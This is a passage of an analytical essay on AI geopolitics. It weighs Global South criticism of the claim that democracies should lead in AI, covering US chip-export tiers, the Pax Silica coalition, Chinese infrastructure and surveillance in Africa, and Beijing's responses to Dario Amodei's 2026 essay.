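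That difference weakens the comparison, since Kenyans could refuse labelling jobs, unlike colonial subjects made to do forced labour. But the trade still follows a familiar pattern, in which poor countries export cheap inputs and import expensive products. A Chinese lead might produce the same pattern. The objection therefore counts against the promise that everyone would gain if democracies led, but it doesn't show that they should not lead.

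The memory of earlier missions is more directly relevant to the democratic language. In Berlin in 1885, European governments agreed on rules for dividing Africa and promised its people the "blessings of civilization". Leopold II of Belgium used such language to acquire the Congo, where his regime of forced labour brought violence, hunger and disease that killed millions. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly in the name of democracy.

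Simon Allison, a South African journalist, connects this history with AI in *This time around, the colonisers have AI* (Allison). He was responding to a Munich speech in which Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, invited Europe to help "renew the greatest civilisation in human history". South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, answered that the world should avoid "a new form of colonialism". The parts of Rubio's speech that Allison quotes don't mention AI. Allison makes the connection through the technology executives who support Donald Trump, and through Gaza, where Israel relied on AI tools and where 83% of the dead were civilians, according to a *Guardian* report he cites. That figure doesn't show how many people would have lived without the army's use of AI. But Israel is a democracy, so its conduct is relevant to the premise that democracies would use powerful AI better.

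This history explains why people who have heard such promises before want guarantees, even from someone sincere, but it does not show what Dario Amodei intends.

### How Washington sorts its partners

American policy is a better guide than speeches to what other countries can expect. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Companies in 18 allied countries and territories could buy them with few limits. Most other countries could import roughly 50,000 chips each through 2027, unless they negotiated for more. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them.

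No African or Latin American country was in the top tier. India, the world's most populous democracy, was in the middle tier with Saudi Arabia. The European Commission objected because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Kratsios reminded his hosts in New Delhi that the rule had placed India in a "second tier".

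The Trump administration's alternative is to sell foreign countries chips, data centres, models and software as a package through its American AI Exports Program. Kratsios announced loans and other finance for developing countries, a scheme to include their own companies in the package, and a Peace Corps branch that would send volunteers with technical skills. He described these as ways for countries to gain "sovereignty", and said of American data centres, "They build it; it's yours." Brookings, a Washington think tank, saw his language as a sign that the administration was willing to adapt its pitch to local needs.

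The offer is valuable to a country with no data centres. But a government that owns American chips still needs Washington's permission to replace them, and may need an American company to keep the models up to date. *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* finds the American argument more serious than "buy American", but observes that many countries are hedging against the premise behind it. The tiers gave them a reason to hedge, since one administration introduced limits on India's imports and the next removed them within four months. Indian voters had no say in either decision.

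The State Department's Pax Silica coalition, which began in December 2025, is more selective. Its members cooperate to secure supplies of minerals, chips and energy for AI. By February 2026 it had 11 signatories, according to CIOL, an Indian technology publication. The table compares its membership with the 2025 tiers.

| Countries | Chip access under the 2025 rule | Pax Silica, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
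| Australia, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Top tier | Signed |
| Greece, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, UAE | Middle tier | Signed |
| Canada, Netherlands, Taiwan | Top tier | Joined early talks but did not sign |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | Middle tier | Outside |
| China, Russia | Shut out | Outside |

Six of the ten countries that signed Pax Silica alongside the United States had been in the middle tier a year earlier. Neither list groups countries by how they are governed. Pax Silica includes two absolute or near-absolute monarchies, while Brazil, a democracy, was not included in the discussions, according to Dias. She writes that Washington chose members for their role in supplying strategic inputs. Brazil's absence is odd by that standard, because she also says Brazil has the world's second-largest reserves of critical minerals.

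Business Standard's *India joins Pax Silica Declaration* (2026) describes Pax Silica as an arrangement among "allies and trusted partners", and American officials don't present it as a league of democracies. Entrepreneur India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026) quotes Jacob Helberg, who was on the commission that proposed an AGI Manhattan Project and now runs Pax Silica at the State Department, as saying it was "really not about China, it is about America". The US government is also trying out a "concierge service" to help members buy American chips. Pax Silica admitted Qatar before Brazil, and anyone who promises the Global South a coalition open to all democracies should explain why.

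### Governments that want American technology

India signed the Pax Silica declaration on 20 February, a day after Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to become a "global common good". Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) cites an expert who thinks membership will let Delhi help shape the global AI order. India also wanted to depend less on Chinese minerals. Fortune (2026) reports that signing helped repair relations with Washington after a dispute over Indian purchases of Russian oil.

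Rafael Zanatta, who directs the Brazilian organisation Data Privacy Brasil and attended the summit, was disappointed. He said Modi had spent a year building up minerals, chips, data centres and a trained workforce in a way "very much aligned with what the US wants and needs". The description is fair, but it doesn't show that Modi misjudged India's interests. A large country with many software engineers may gain more from being an early partner than from waiting for the UN to agree on rules.

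Brazil's conduct was less defiant than Lula's speech. After speaking, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promoted his own plan to attract data centres, and posed for a photograph. Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. Lula can buy from Google and still want international rules for it, but Brazilian procurement caused some of the dependence he complains about.

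Okolo does not want the United States to withdraw either because, in her view, African governments would then have fewer suppliers to play off against one another. In *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026), she warns that the United States risks being left out of the arrangements shaping AI governance for most of the world's people, while China quietly builds influence by helping other countries develop their AI capacity. She notes that American cuts to foreign aid ended many digital projects in Africa.

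### Surveillance from China and elsewhere

Chinese companies have built much of Africa's digital infrastructure. Okolo reports that Huawei has pledged more than $400 million for data centres and 5G laboratories, and that Chinese firms are financing ten times as much new power capacity on the continent as American ones. *The United States, China, and AI Competition in Africa* adds that China offers developing countries packages that include surveillance technology as well as networks and payment systems.

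Press reports suggest that some Africans have already experienced what critics of China fear. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that computers in the African Union's headquarters, which China had paid for and built, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. Chinese officials called the report absurd. The next year the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan security officers access the messages of Bobi Wine, an opposition politician. Huawei denied it. If the reports are right, they are more direct evidence than anything in Anthropic's forecasts for the third premise of the democratic-lead claim, that an autocracy would use AI for repression and coercion.

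The Ugandan case also shows the limits of that premise. Uganda's own government wanted to read Wine's messages, and it could have bought the means elsewhere. Mexican officials used Pegasus, spyware from the Israeli company NSO Group, against journalists and human rights lawyers, and both Israel and Mexico are democracies. Okolo worries that the United Arab Emirates' growing involvement in Africa, like Russia's, could encourage authoritarian government. The UAE has announced $1 billion for AI there and, she writes, has supplied weapons and money to autocrats and paramilitary forces in Sudan, Libya and Ethiopia. It is also a member of Pax Silica and a favoured buyer of American chips, so an American lead could help spread the repression that advocates of that lead want to prevent.

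ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026) finds a similar inconsistency. The Indian news site reported Anthropic's warning that the Chinese army could obtain advanced AI, then noted that the Pentagon had just signed agreements with eight American companies to become an "AI-first fighting force". A reader in Delhi may want to know what limits either military accepts, even if an American might see one as a threat and the other as protection.

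### Beijing's reply to Amodei

Chinese officials responded within two days to Amodei's September 2026 essay on pacing AI. The essay called for a slowdown, but also for tighter chip limits that would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Guo said all parties should develop AI "for good and for all".

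A harsher statement from the commerce ministry is often mistakenly linked to the essay. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called the essay proof that America is pursuing "technological hegemony". But the ministry used that phrase on 9 September, three days before Amodei published the essay. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) shows that the ministry was responding to American agencies that had accused Chinese companies of copying American models through industrial-scale distillation.

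The ministry called distillation a normal practice and accused the United States of double standards, since American companies had distilled Chinese models too. This answers only part of the complaint, because Chinese developers often publish their models for anyone to use, while American companies forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. Xinhua's report of the ministry's reply also doesn't address the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic complains of.

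The most detailed criticism came from the state-run newspaper Global Times, whose editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang finds it contradictory to ask China to cooperate on safety while trying to slow its progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues Amodei wants to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, says an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe AI will decide the future of civilisation, which raises the company's valuation and its importance to the government.

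Liu's argument resembles those of American critics, and its source doesn't make it wrong. Xiang's is weaker, because rivals can restrict each other's technology and still cooperate to avoid a disaster, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. However, Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also denied China the computing power for frontier AI. Amodei expects China to agree to a slowdown because it would share the danger, but Chinese officials may suspect that slowing down would keep their country in second place.

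### China's language of shared humanity

Beijing has proposed its own international order for AI. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, which states that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold others back. In 2024 China sponsored a UN resolution on helping developing countries build their AI abilities, a few months after the United States had sponsored one on safe AI for development. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global regulation.

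The four tests for democratic language apply equally well to China's proposals. China would gain if they succeeded. A norm against exclusive groups would undermine the export controls, a headquarters in Shanghai would bring influence, and Huawei and Alibaba could win customers in the countries China helped. As with Anthropic, that alone doesn't discredit the proposals.

There is little evidence of China sacrificing its own interests. Chinese companies give away valuable models, which could be generous. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, appears to believe in the practice. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he writes that everyone should have open, cheap access to the most advanced AI, and that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it. But free models also draw users away from American companies, so they don't show what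 China would do if sharing went against its interests. Beijing would provide better evidence by publishing a list of the police forces that buy Chinese surveillance systems and refusing sales to those that use them against opposition politicians.

China does worst on applying its standards consistently. It objects to American control over other countries' technology, but its own rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Liu's post illustrates the result. He began describing a future in which AI freed people from want, called it communism, and then stopped because he feared censors would block the post. Beijing's initiative promises equality to states, so it protects a government's right to run its own AI policy but offers nothing to Uyghurs under government surveillance.

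Censorship also makes the published criticism of Amodei weaker evidence. Global Times supported its case with doubts about him from the BBC and *The Atlantic*, but no Chinese newspaper could assemble experts to attack Xi's AI policy in the same way. People's Daily Online republished the Global Times article, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated the attack three days later in *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026). All three rely on the same experts. The experts may well believe what they say, but their agreement with the government is weak evidence because they could not safely have disagreed in print.

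The last test was whether a value would still support the same policy if someone else led. For China, the question is whether it shares technology in fields where it is ahead. It leads the world in processing rare earths, the metals used in magnets for motors and electronics, and in December 2023 it banned the export of technology for extracting and separating them. Beijing cited national security, as Washington does for its limits on chip exports. This is only one example, but it suggests that China favours openness where it is behind and control where it is ahead.

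Beijing's language of shared humanity serves at least partly as cover for its own advantage, but some of the content is sensible. Xin Qiang of Fudan University, quoted in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), warns that a winner-takes-all approach would leave the major powers without basic safeguards. Max Tegmark, who is based in Massachusetts, makes a similar argument.

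### Whether the critics have to trust either power

Most of the Global South critics who spoke or wrote in 2026 reject the democratic-lead claim without trusting China. Lula named the Chinese proposal and said it could not replace the UN. Okolo warns that Chinese-built infrastructure could give Beijing leverage. In *Building AI on African Terms*, Bulelani Jili, who has studied Chinese surveillance technology in Africa, describes anxiety about dependence on both powers (Jili, 2026). The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reports the view at a summit in Kigali that Africa should copy neither Silicon Valley nor Shenzhen.

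*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), by the Brazilian scholar Edemilson Paraná, appeared in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine. Paraná writes that the language of a race is "not politically neutral", but he blames both the United States and China for the escalation, since American restrictions push China towards self-reliance and Chinese advances then seem to justify more restrictions. Readers can check that argument without trusting the magazine, though it is unlikely to publish an equally frank article about Xinjiang.

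A government that distrusts both powers must still decide what to buy. Okolo recommends using several suppliers, requiring their systems to work together, and sharing computing centres among African countries. This costs more than accepting one supplier's package, and a small country may lack the engineers to run two systems. Minerals give some countries bargaining power, but the African Union's plan to process more of them locally is not binding. A UN body with real authority would need the consent of the United States, which has refused.

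An advocate of the democratic-lead claim can fairly reply that none of this would stop China from taking the lead, and that a Kenyan might be worse off if it did. The critics can accept that and still object to the terms of Amodei's coalition. He could answer much of their objection by inviting Brazil, India and South Africa to help write its membership standards from the start.
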